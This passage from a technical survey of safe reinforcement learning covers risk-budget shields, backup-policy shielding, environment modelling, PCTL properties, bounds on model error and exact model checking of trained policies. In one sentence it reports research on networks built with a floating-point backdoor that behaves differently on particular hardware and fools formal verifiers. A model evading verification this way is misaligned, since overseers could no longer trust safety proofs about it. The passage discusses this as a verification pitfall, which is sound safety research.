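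The method then adds a number *q* to the state, the largest probability of failure that the agent may still run. It starts at the overall limit *p*. With every action *a*, the agent also chooses a budget α(*s'*) for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The first rule prevents the average budget from rising. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within the budget it receives. Since β is 1 in an unsafe state, a failure always uses a budget of 1. If an agent starts with a budget of *p* and its average budget never rises, its probability of failure is therefore at most *p*.

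With a limit of 0.06, the agent in the corridor can go fast at A or at B, but almost never at both. Going fast at A carries a crash risk of 0.05, which leaves a budget of (0.06 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ 0.0105 for B. The crash risk at B is 0.01 if the agent goes slow and 0.05 if it goes fast, so it has to go slow there or, if it chooses at random, go fast with a probability of at most 1.3%. If it goes slow at A, it reaches B with a budget of (0.06 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.0505, which is enough to go fast.

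The guarantee holds from the first training run, with any learning algorithm. Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under an exact shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. If the shield is computed with a small error, the reward is still close to that optimum, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit.

The method requires a finite number of states and a known probability for every transition that matters for safety. Court and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The model can leave out everything else, including the rewards. The model for their version of Pac-Man left out the coins and still had more than 100,000 states.

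Shielded PPO agents stayed within the limit throughout training on six tasks, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. They learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on two where they had to cross a bridge over lava. Ordinary PPO had an easier problem on those two because it could ignore the lava and head straight for the goal. CPO and Lagrangian PPO, two of the constrained methods from the previous section, seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward than the shielded agents. A shield can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how hard the safe route is to find and whether the unshielded agent has to be safe at all.

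Newer methods try to work without a complete model, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. *ProSh* (2025) also adds a risk budget to the state, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and the theory focuses on deterministic environments. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield with new data. To collect that data, the agent sometimes has to explore beyond what the shield allows, so there is a trade-off between safety and exploration. The convergence argument for fixed shields also doesn't cover a shield that changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. On simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that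 checks one step at a time, and the agents performed equally well.

### Continuous systems and backup policies

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a designer cannot go through its states one by one. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed checking only the states that the robot is about to enter. The method requires a backup policy, such as braking, and an invariant set of safe states in which the backup policy can keep the robot forever. At every step, the shield does the following:

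1. It simulates the action that the learned policy has chosen.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to *N* steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the shield executes the learned policy's action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy's action.

In the cruise-control example from the first section, the backup policy is to brake, and the invariant set contains all states in which the car has a positive gap and is no faster than the car ahead. Suppose the agent is closing in at 4 metres per second and chooses to accelerate for one second. This would use 4.5 metres of the gap and raise the closing speed to 5 metres per second. Braking would then use another 12.5 metres, so the shield allows the agent to accelerate if the gap is more than 17 metres and makes it brake otherwise.

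The proof of safety assumes that the robot starts in the invariant set. The shield executes a learned action only if the backup policy can recover from the resulting state. Otherwise, the robot continues a recovery that an earlier check confirmed. The proof also assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles. It does not establish how well the backup policy performs the task.

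A poor backup policy can seriously hinder learning. If it stops the agent in front of every obstacle, the agent never learns to steer around one. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner that searches for a recovery that also makes progress on the task. They still use the backup policy to check that each planned state is recoverable, and it takes over if the planner finds nothing. On eight tasks with moving obstacles, their method averaged about 21 interventions per episode, compared with about 90 for the original method. With the original method, interventions often became more frequent during training because the agent headed more directly for the goal and encountered the same obstacles. The planner took about 0.4 seconds per step when active, and it still needs a perfect deterministic model.

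*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction, learns them from the agent's experience. For each future step, the shield computes a region that should contain the true state with high probability, rather than simulating a single path. It allows the learned action only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies within the invariant set.

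Each check may fail with some small probability, and the sum of these probabilities bounds the risk of the whole run. In one experiment with a tolerance of 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the bound on total risk was 0.1. A probabilistic shield with a fixed threshold lacks this bound. The bound holds only if someone supplies a backup controller and its invariant set, the statistical model is well calibrated, and the predicted states are close to normally distributed.

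Goodall and Belardinelli tested ten tasks with five runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no safety violations on any task, while Lagrangian PPO had a safety probability of zero on four of them. Shielding sometimes greatly reduced the reward. On one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the shielded agent earned 31 points, while Lagrangian PPO earned 171 with a safety probability of 0.81. The shielded agents also had violations early in training, before the statistical model was accurate. On the most complex task, a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so.

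### Removing the shield after training

These guarantees end when someone removes the shield, and the agent may not have learned to be safe on its own. In the corridor, an agent behind a pre-shield that forbids going fast never tries that action. Its network may still give "fast" a high score, and nothing in training would correct that.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this with deep Q-learning agents in *Snake*. Some trained without a shield, some with an ordinary shield, and some with a shield that also penalized every blocked action, by 100 points for one agent. All the shielded agents did better during training. But in most experiments, they behaved less safely once the shield was removed than agents that had never had one, and the penalties did not change this. Plausibly, the shielded agents rarely got into dangerous situations and so had little practice at getting out of them.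 In an earlier experiment with a simpler learner, an agent that kept its shield won 96 of 100 games, while an unshielded agent won 54.

Goodall and Belardinelli likewise found that their learned policies were unsafe without the shield at the end of training. Banerjee and colleagues had more success teaching agents to avoid interventions. They penalised actions that triggered the shield and let the agent learn from the planner's alternatives, but on the hardest tasks the shield still intervened about 20 times per episode.

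Carr and colleagues report a more favourable result. Their agents learned to imitate the shield when it was phased out gradually, and kept the performance gains it had given them. They suggest phasing out a shield when it is overly cautious and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical. Once the shield is removed, any safety claim about the policy needs its own proof. Carr and colleagues note that this proof can be simpler than one that includes the shield, because it only has to cover the network.

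## Preparing the environment model, the safety property and the policy

Proving a trained network safe requires a model of the environment, a statement of what must not happen, and the policy itself. The proof holds only for that model, property and policy. If any of them differs from what runs in the real world, even a correct proof may not apply to the real system.

### What goes into the model

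Bacci and colleagues write the closed loop as three equations:

$$x_t=f(x_{t-1},a_t)+c_t,\qquad y_t=g(x_t)+d_t,\qquad a_t=\sigma(y_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step *t*. The update rule *f* gives the next state from the present state and the action, and the disturbance $c_t$ stands for anything else that moves the state, such as wind. The agent sees only an observation $y_t$, which is a function *g* of the state plus sensor noise $d_t$, and the policy σ computes each action from the previous observation. The modeller must also specify the set of starting states and the sets of possible disturbances and noise.

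During training, Bacci and colleagues draw starting states, disturbances and noise at random from these sets. When verifying, they ignore the probabilities and allow any value from the sets at any step, so a proof also covers unlucky sequences that never came up in training.

| Part of the model | In the cruise-control example | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Every 0.1 seconds, the agent's speed changes by 0.1 metres per second | Physics, or the code of a simulator |
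| Starting states | A range of gaps, with the agent's car at 36 metres per second | The conditions in which the agent will start work |
| Disturbances | None | Measured differences between predicted and actual motion |
| Sensor noise | Up to 0.05 on distance and on speed | Sensor specifications and tests |
| Actuator faults | None | Reliability records |

Developers can also learn the update rule from data, which a later section covers.

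The starting states are worth checking by hand. As printed, the cruise-control experiment starts with the agent's car 30 to 50 metres behind the lead car and closing at 8 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 32 metres to remove that closing speed, so an agent that starts less than 32 metres behind would crash even if it always braked. Bacci and colleagues nevertheless report agents that passed, so the experiments presumably used other numbers. Anyone relying on such a result needs to know which numbers the verifier received.

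An environment model usually needs probabilities to represent faults. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model without sensor and actuator faults is too optimistic, while one in which sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), add a fault model to an otherwise deterministic environment. For each action the agent chooses, the fault model gives the probabilities of the action sequences that may happen within the step. For example, an action that fails with probability *p* becomes an empty sequence with probability *p*, and a "sticky" action happens twice with probability *p*.

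In such a fault model, an empty sequence leaves the state unchanged, which is reasonable for a robot that stands still between moves but far too optimistic for a moving car, because the gap keeps shrinking while the brakes fail. A better model for the car would replace the failed braking action with coasting. If there are too few data to estimate probabilities, the modeller can treat the possible outcomes as an opponent's choices, as in the safety games used to compute absolute shields.

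### What the model may leave out

A smaller model is easier to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues recommend dropping every feature that is irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature and the destination for a delivery drone. This works for a shield, which does not depend on the network's internals. It can cause problems when verifying a policy, because the network may base its actions on a feature that has no effect on safety by itself.

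Suppose the corridor has a light that is sometimes on. The light doesn't affect the crash probabilities at a given speed, but the agent has learned to go fast when it is on and slow when it is off. If the model omits the light, the network still needs a value for that input. If that value is "off", verification gives a crash probability of 0.0199, but the actual probability is 0.0975 when the light stays on. So the modeller can drop a feature outright only if the policy ignores it too. Otherwise the proof has to hold for every value the feature could take.

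Bacci and colleagues do both. In cruise control, only the gap between the cars matters, and the network's only inputs are the gap and the speed of the car it controls, so the model can omit the cars' absolute positions. In cart-pole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, the cart's position is one of the network's inputs. The proof leaves this position out, so it must hold wherever the cart is. To allow this, Bacci and colleagues removed the task's usual limits on the cart's position, so their proofs cover the pole falling over but not the cart going out of bounds.

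Simplifying what the agent sees also narrows what verification can establish. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, verified an agent for *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their result applies only to a simplified version of the game, which has fewer pixels than the original and keeps the chicken in the middle column. Cameras raise a harder problem, because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. Verification has the same limitation unless the environment model includes the vision system's errors.

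### Stating the property

A safety property needs three parts: the unsafe states, the horizon, and the highest acceptable probability of failure. Researchers usually write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for probabilities of events over time. PRISM's *Property Specification*, part of the manual for a widely used model checker, gives this example:

`P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`

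The formula is easiest to read from the right. The unsafe states are those with more than five errors. `F<=100` means "at some point within 100 steps", and `P<0.1` requires the probability of this to be below 0.1. Without the step limit after `F`, the horizon is unlimited. Papers often write ◇ instead of `F`.

Other common operators are `X` for "next", `G` for "always" and `U` for "until", while `!` means "not". The table shows them applied to the agent that always goes slow in the corridor.

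| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `P<=0.03 [ F<=2 "crash" ]` | A crash within two steps has a probability of at most 0.03 | True |
| `P=? [ F<=1 "crash" ]` | How likely is a crash in the first step? | 0.01 |
| `P=? [ F "crash" ]` | How likely is a crash at any time? | 0.0199 |
| `P=? [ G !"crash" ]` | How likely is it that no crash ever happens? | 0.9801 |
| `P=? [ !"crash" U "exit" ]` | How likely is the agent to reach the exit without crashing first? | 0.9801 |

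The versions with a question mark return a number instead of true or false. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, explains that they are not strictly part of PCTL, but that the number shows whether any given threshold is met. For example, an agent that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 meets a requirement of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` give the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies, which for a crash in the corridor are 0.0199 and 0.0975. If the minimum crash probability is above the allowed threshold, retraining will not help, because no policy can meet the requirement.

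The last two rows of the table agree only because every run in the corridor ends in a crash or at the exit. If the agent could also stand still, it could avoid a crash with probability 1 by never moving, but it would then reach the exit with probability 0. An "until" formula therefore rules out agents that are safe because they do nothing.

Most real systems can start in many states. PRISM counts a threshold formula as true only if it holds from all of them, and answers a question-mark formula with the range of values across them. Bacci and Parker's 2020 paper poses two problems: finding the starting states from which the failure probability is below the threshold, and finding the highest failure probability over a given set of starting states. The first is useful when an agent is safe from most starting states but not all, because its operator may be able to avoid the unsafe ones.

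### Why small risks become certain over unlimited time

The endless corridor from the first section, where even the always-slow agent is certain to crash, is one case of a general rule. If a system fails with a probability of at least *p* at every step, whatever the state, its chance of surviving *k* steps is at most

$$(1-p)^k,$$

which approaches zero as *k* grows, however small *p* is. The cruise-control model has 36,000 steps per hour. A failure probability of one in a million per step looks negligible, but it adds up to 3.5% over an hour and 97% over 100 hours.

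The argument requires *p* to stay above some fixed positive value forever. It does not apply in the corridor, where the run ends after at most two steps and the unlimited-time probability is still 0.0199. It also fails if the risk shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the failure probability is 0.01 in the first step and halves with each step after that, the total risk is at most 0.02.

However, a system that runs indefinitely and could fail at any moment cannot meet any failure-probability threshold below 1. The property then needs either a finite horizon or the absolute standard of Bacci and colleagues, which depends on the model's limits on disturbances. If real gusts of wind occasionally exceed those limits, the proof holds only until the first gust that does.

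### Verifying the policy that will actually run

PPO and similar methods train policies that sample each action from a probability distribution. Some developers deploy them that way, while others have the agent always take its most likely action. These are different policies and can have very different risks.

Suppose an agent in the corridor goes fast 30% of the time at each place. Its crash probability at each place is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022, so its total risk is 0.022 + 0.978 × 0.022 = 0.0435. Going slow is its most likely action at each place, and an agent that always goes slow has a total risk of 0.0199. With a threshold of 0.03, only the second agent passes. If someone verifies the second agent but deploys the first, the real risk is more than twice the verified risk.

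Restricting a policy to its most likely actions can make it less safe. The best policy under a cost limit of 0.05, calculated in the section on constrained training, goes fast at A with probability 0.76 and always goes slow at B. If it took only its most likely actions, it would always go fast at A, which would raise the risk from 0.05 to 0.0595 and exceed the limit.

Gross and Spieker verify the random version directly. They weight each action's outcomes by the probability that the policy π chooses that action:

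$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

In a simplified version of *Crazy Climber*, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the agent's collision probability was 0.0 when it always took the most likely action and 1.0 when it sampled actions using the probabilities it had learned. The property had no time limit, which may explain the difference, since even a rare wrong move eventually leads to a collision. In two other games, the risk was the same for both ways of choosing actions. Verifying the sampled policy took longer because it can reach more states. For *Crazy Climber*, the number of states rose from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

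The deployed policy also includes the code around the network. When the network gives its highest score to an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross describes. If the corridor agent's network chose an unavailable third action, this rule would make the agent go fast, because "fast" comes before "slow". The proof applies to the deployed agent only if its controller follows the same rule.

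Arithmetic can also differ, because many verifiers analyse a network using exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds every result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on particular hardware, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. In a network without such a backdoor, rounding matters mainly where two actions have almost equal scores. Still, a careful claim specifies the numerical format and hardware as well as the network.

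Finally, any later change to the network, even an apparent improvement, requires a new proof. Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks and then edit the weights to make the networks agree more often with a list of optimal actions. In one of six runs with a requirement about fuel reserves, the editing raised agreement to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement.

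### Memory, several agents and transformers

The calculations so far assume that a policy's action depends only on the current observation. Many agents need memory because a single observation leaves out something important, such as the speed of another car. The verifier then has to include the memory in the state. If the corridor agent remembers whether it went fast at A, place B splits into two states, one for each memory.

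Two memories are easy to handle, but a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers from one step to the next, can have vastly more. Even if each of 64 numbers is rounded to one of two values, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations. Very few of these may ever occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that current methods have no good way to tell which ones can, so these methods may report failures that depend on an impossible memory. Following every possible history avoids this problem, but the number of histories grows quickly. If each step has two possible outcomes, 30 steps produce about a billion histories.

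With several agents, the state has to describe all of them. Five robots that can each be in 100 places have 10 billion possible combinations of positions. Checking the robots one at a time takes much less computation, and Marzari and colleagues define violations of one type of team property in a way that allows this. But they don't establish when such checks ensure that the whole team is safe. For example, two robots can each make a sensible move into the same empty space and collide. If the other agents' policies aren't known, the modeller can treat those agents as opponents. This gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer agents will satisfy it.

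Methods that analyse a network's internal calculations are hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind large language models. Many of these methods require the network to be piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs can be divided into regions and the network computes a linear function in each one. A transformer's attention mechanism is not piecewise linear. Transformers also often take histories of varying length as input, which raises the problem of memory again.

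Methods that only query the network for its action in each state avoid the first difficulty. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, verified language models this way on small tasks such as crossing a frozen lake. For each reachable state, one function writes a prompt, the language model replies, and another function extracts an action from the reply. The result covers the model and both functions together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own proof. They avoided the memory problem by putting only the current state into each prompt, and fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same reply. A deployed model that samples a new reply each time would also be a different policy.

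This approach therefore works with networks of any size and type. According to Gross and Spieker, it requires a policy without memory, and the states and actions must be discrete. There must also be few enough states to query the network in each one.

### How far an inaccurate model can mislead

Suppose the modeller has done all this correctly, except that the probabilities are slightly wrong. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities of the closed loop and $\hat P$ those in the model. Assume that from any state, the model's probability of landing in any given set of next states is wrong by at most δ. Write $F_k$ for the true probability of failure within *k* steps and $\hat F_k$ for the verified one. For a safe state *s*, the recursion from the first section gives

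$$\begin{aligned}
F_k(s)-\hat F_k(s)={}&\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,\big[F_{k-1}(s')-\hat F_{k-1}(s')\big]\\
&+\sum_{s'}\big[P(s,s')-\hat P(s,s')\big]\,\hat F_{k-1}(s').
\end{aligned}$$

The first sum is an average of the errors for *k* − 1 steps, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The second is the error from the present step. It is at most δ in size, because $\hat F_{k-1}$ is a probability and lies between 0 and 1. Each step thus adds at most δ. With no steps left there is no error, so

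$$\big|F_k(s)-\hat F_k(s)\big|\le k\,\delta.$$

In the corridor, suppose that the true probability of a crash when going slow is 0.02 instead of 0.01. The always-slow agent's true risk is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396, compared with the verified 0.0199. The difference is 0.0197, just within the bound of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The agent would therefore pass verification against a threshold of 0.03 even though its true risk exceeds that threshold.

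*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves the linear bound in a more general form, along with a sharper one. In the notation used here, the sharper bound is

$$1-(1-\delta)^k.$$

The two bounds are nearly equal when *k*δ is small. With δ = 0.001, the linear bound is 0.1 for 100 steps and the sharper one is 0.095. For 1,000 steps, the linear bound reaches 1, which is uninformative, while the sharper one is 0.63. Neither is much use for a long horizon unless the model is extremely accurate.

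To keep the error in a 1,000-step result below 0.01, δ has to be about 0.00001. Measuring a crash probability of 0.01 to that precision with 95% confidence takes roughly 400 million trials of a single action in a single state.

These bounds cover the worst case, in which errors occur everywhere and always push in the same direction. Varying the doubtful probabilities to see how the result changes is often more informative. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) argues that a satisfactory result should include this sensitivity. If going slow has a crash probability of *q*, the always-slow agent's risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)². Near *q* = 0.01, each increase of 0.001 in *q* adds about 0.002 to the risk. The agent stays below a threshold of 0.03 as long as *q* is at most 0.015, which an engineer can compare with the available data.

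Shields have the same problem. A shield that forbids going fast also leaves the agent with a risk of 0.0396 if the slow action is twice as dangerous as modelled. Court and colleagues' risk budget strictly limits total risk to *p* when the model is accurate, but only to *p* + *k*δ when the model is off by δ. A proof that unsafe states are unreachable, like an absolute shield, doesn't depend on the probabilities, but a single missing transition can void it. Training under a cost limit is also affected if the simulator is inaccurate, because the cost is measured in the simulator.

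Verifying a finished policy requires the model to be accurate only for the states the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. For a shield, the model must also be accurate for the other actions the shield might allow. If the model puts the crash probability of going fast at 0.02 when it is really 0.05, the proof for the always-slow agent is unaffected. But a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.03 would calculate a risk of 0.0298 for going fast at A and allow it, when the true risk is 0.0595.

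### Allowing for model error

The simplest remedy is to enlarge the set of disturbances until it covers the possible errors. If the real next state always lies within the range the model allows, a proof for the model holds for the real system too. In the cruise-control example from the section on shields, the agent could accelerate for one second if the gap was more than 17 metres, assuming the brakes slow the car at exactly 1 metre per second squared. If the brakes might deliver only 0.8, stopping the approach takes 15.6 metres instead of 12.5, and the required gap grows to 20.1 metres. A wider range makes a shield more restrictive, and fewer agents pass verification.

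For probabilities, the modeller can replace each number with an interval and calculate the worst case:

$$F_k(s)=\max_{P}\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,F_{k-1}(s'),$$

where the maximum is over all transition probabilities that fit the intervals. If going slow has a crash probability between 0.005 and 0.02, the always-slow agent's risk lies between 0.010 and 0.0396. It therefore passes a threshold of 0.05 whatever the exact value, but not one of 0.03. This method usually gives a tighter result than *k*δ because it takes account of where the uncertainty is. An error in a state that the agent rarely visits, or from which it can hardly fail, barely changes the answer.

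Both remedies depend on the modeller choosing wide enough ranges. A third remedy is to keep checking that the model still fits while the agent runs. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) derive two automatic checks from a machine-checked safety proof. The controller monitor tests whether the chosen action is allowed under the proof, and the model monitor tests whether the state that followed is consistent with the model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the first as ensuring that the controller is safe and the second as looking for a mismatch between model and system.

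Fulton and Platzer start with several candidate models and a safety proof for each. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It discards every model that can't explain the last observed transition.
2. It works out which actions are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It chooses one of those actions, using any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For the car with uncertain brakes, the candidate models might have braking strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. At first the agent has to keep the 20.1-metre gap that the weakest brakes require. Once it has braked and measured the change in speed, it can discard the models that don't match. If the brakes are at full strength, 17 metres is enough. One version of the algorithm favours safe actions that will rule out models, so the agent can stop being overly cautious sooner.

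Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the starting models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining models. To make it more likely that one model is accurate, they offer automatic ways to produce new models from an existing one. One of these adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjusts the controller and the safety proof to match. In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, their agent had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that used a single model.

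If none of the candidate models is accurate, the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor may detect the mismatch, but only after a step has gone differently from what the models allow, which may be too late. A model monitor attached to a verified agent can therefore warn that the proof no longer applies, but it does not make the agent safe, so the system also needs a fallback, such as braking.

Runtime checks are also slow to detect wrong probabilities. A single transition can contradict a model that rules it out, but one crash while going slow is compatible with a crash probability of either 0.01 or 0.02. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence either way takes about 1,500 slow passages. If the true probability is 0.02, the agent will have crashed about 30 times by then.

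## Computing the exact failure probability in a finite environment

If an environment model has finitely many states and actions, a computer can visit every state the trained agent might reach and calculate the agent's probability of failure. The tool COOL-MC does this for agents that always take the same action in a given state. Gross and Spieker extended the method in 2024 to agents that choose their actions at random.

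### Building the Markov chain

The inputs are a Markov decision process written in PRISM's modelling language, the trained policy and a PCTL property. Gross and Spieker then proceed as follows:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Query the policy for the probability of each action in that state.
3. Keep only the actions with a probability above zero, and look up in the model which states can follow each one.
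4. Add those states, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every state not yet visited.
5. When no new states appear, combine the actions in each state into a single set of transition probabilities.
6. Pass the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm.

Step 5 uses the formula for random policies from the previous section, which weights each action's outcomes by the probability that the policy chooses that action. In the original version of *COOL-MC*, the policy returns one action per state, so this weighting is unnecessary.

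Suppose the corridor agent goes fast at A with probability 0.4 and always goes slow at B. The construction starts at A, where both actions are possible:

- A to crash: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.026
- A to B: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.974

The policy never goes fast at B, so step 3 removes that action. From B, the agent crashes with probability 0.01 and reaches the exit with probability 0.99. The resulting chain has four states and no choices.

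The construction can stop at any state where the property is already settled. In the bridge-maintenance study *COOL-MC*, an agent plans 20 years of repairs for three bridges on a shared budget. The chain for "some bridge fails" has 27,856 states. The chain for "some bridge is in poor condition" has only 5,174, because bridges reach poor condition long before they fail.

The result therefore doesn't cover anything that happens after the stopping point. Gross verified six networks that control a taxi, and all six completed two jobs with probability 1. When the model required a third job, four of them still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The two-job check could not have detected these failures because it stopped at the end of the second job.

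### Solving the chain

For a property without a time limit, let $x(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s*. These probabilities satisfy

$$x(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ 0 & \text{if no unsafe state can be reached from } s\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line matters because a run that reaches the exit stays there. Without it, the equation for the exit would be $x=x$, which any number satisfies. In the corridor, the equations give $x(B)=0.01$ and

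$$x(A)=0.026+0.974\times 0.01=0.03574.$$

This agent passes at a threshold of 0.05. For a property with a time limit of *k* steps, applying the recursion for $F_k$ from the first section *k* times gives the failure probability.

The solution contains a value for every state, which helps locate the dangerous ones. In Frozen Lake, a standard test, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes and moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. The agent in the 2022 paper fell into a hole with probability 0.18. From one tile that it sometimes slipped onto, its chance of reaching the goal was 0.76. Gross later calculated that no policy can reach the goal with probability above 0.822, so this agent was close to optimal.

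"Exact" here means that the calculation covers all possible runs instead of a sample. Storm's answer still has a small numerical error, and Gross allowed for it by setting thresholds 0.0001 below the theoretical optimum. The always-slow agent in the corridor has a risk of 0.0199, so such a margin would matter if the threshold were 0.02. In such close cases, it is safer to approach the answer from above and below, as Court and colleagues do when computing their shield.

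### What the method requires

The method uses the network only to look up actions, so its internal structure doesn't matter, and a larger network only makes each query slower. Gross and Spieker point out that methods that analyse a network's internal calculations scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. The bridge agent's network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, with nearly 800,000 weights between those layers alone.

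The construction doesn't depend on the training algorithm, for the same reason. It applies equally to networks trained with PPO or deep Q-learning and to Gross's taxi networks, whose weights a language model wrote without training. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the approach to policies that run on noisy quantum hardware.

The method requires finitely many states because the construction ends only when it stops finding new ones. It also requires finitely many actions because step 3 follows each of them separately. The policy must have no memory beyond what the state includes, because the method queries it only once per state.

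Rounding a continuous state to a grid does not remove the first requirement, because the result is exact only for the rounded system. A cruise-control network might brake at gaps of 20.0 and 20.1 metres but accelerate at 20.05, and a check on a grid with 0.1-metre steps would miss the acceleration. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* has this limitation. Its model groups patients' conditions into 716 clusters, and the network receives a cluster's average values rather than an individual patient's.

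### Results on three games

Gross and Spieker trained PPO agents for the simplified versions of *Freeway* and *Crazy Climber* from the previous section, and for *Avoidance*, in which an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They checked each agent twice, once always taking its most likely action and once using its learned action probabilities. They also checked each environment without a policy. Each cell in the table gives the probability, the number of states and the total time.

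| Property | Most likely action only | Policy as trained | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: crosses safely | 0.7 (123; 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496; 11 s) | 1.0 (496; 0.06 s) |
| *Freeway*: turns back after entering the road | 1.0 (21; 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272; 6 s) | 1.0 (272; 0.07 s) |
| *Crazy Climber*: collides | 0.0 (8,192; 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960; 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960; 0.4 s) |
| *Avoidance*: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625; 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625; 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625; 2.0 s) |

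The *Freeway* agent earned one point per crossing, and its average reward over 100 training episodes was 0.78, so a developer relying on that average would have overestimated its success rate of 0.7. Checking the second *Freeway* property showed that the agent is certain to return to its starting position at some point after entering the road, which a developer could not learn from the average reward.

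In all four rows, the policy as trained can reach every state in the environment, so building only the reachable part saves nothing. This is probably because networks of this kind usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so step 3 removes no actions. For a finite horizon, one possible compromise is to drop very unlikely actions. If the dropped actions have a combined probability of at most ε in each state, the bound from the previous section limits the error over *k* steps to *k*ε. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.0001, that is at most 0.01. Over unlimited time this bound is useless, and the gap between 0.0 and 1.0 in *Crazy Climber* shows how large the error can be.

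### What the environment alone can establish

Checking the environment without the policy is much faster, but the model checker can then only calculate the highest or lowest probability over all policies. The 1.0 for *Avoidance* means that some policy is certain to collide within 100 steps, whereas the trained agent collides with probability 0.84.

A policy that is good for one purpose can fall well short of the best possible result for another. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows this in a cooperative board game where players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A policy optimised for winning the game picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while the best policy for that goal does so with probability 0.91.

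These bounds can still show that every agent passes, including any that developers train later, if the highest failure probability is below the threshold. They also show how much an agent could improve. In the sepsis model, every treatment policy has a survival probability between 0.633 and 0.8751, and the trained policy reaches 0.8751. This is unsurprising because the agent first learned to imitate an optimal policy, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during training.

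The bridge agent did less well. Under its policy, a bridge fails within 20 years with probability 0.0355, although another policy has a failure probability of zero. That is an avoidable failure in about one of every 28 such periods, which the bridge study describes as slightly above the minimum. The model's deterioration rates are largely artificial, so these numbers are weak evidence about real bridges.

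COOL-MC can also bound a policy's risk when one of its inputs is uncertain. It collects every action the policy would choose for any value of that input within a range, then finds the lowest and highest risk over those actions. In the previous section, the corridor agent went fast when a light was on and slow when it was off. If nobody knows whether the light is on, the agent might take either action at each place, and its risk lies between 0.0199 and 0.0975. The 2022 paper uses this method for a taxi whose fuel gauge is imprecise.

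### Running time and the largest models

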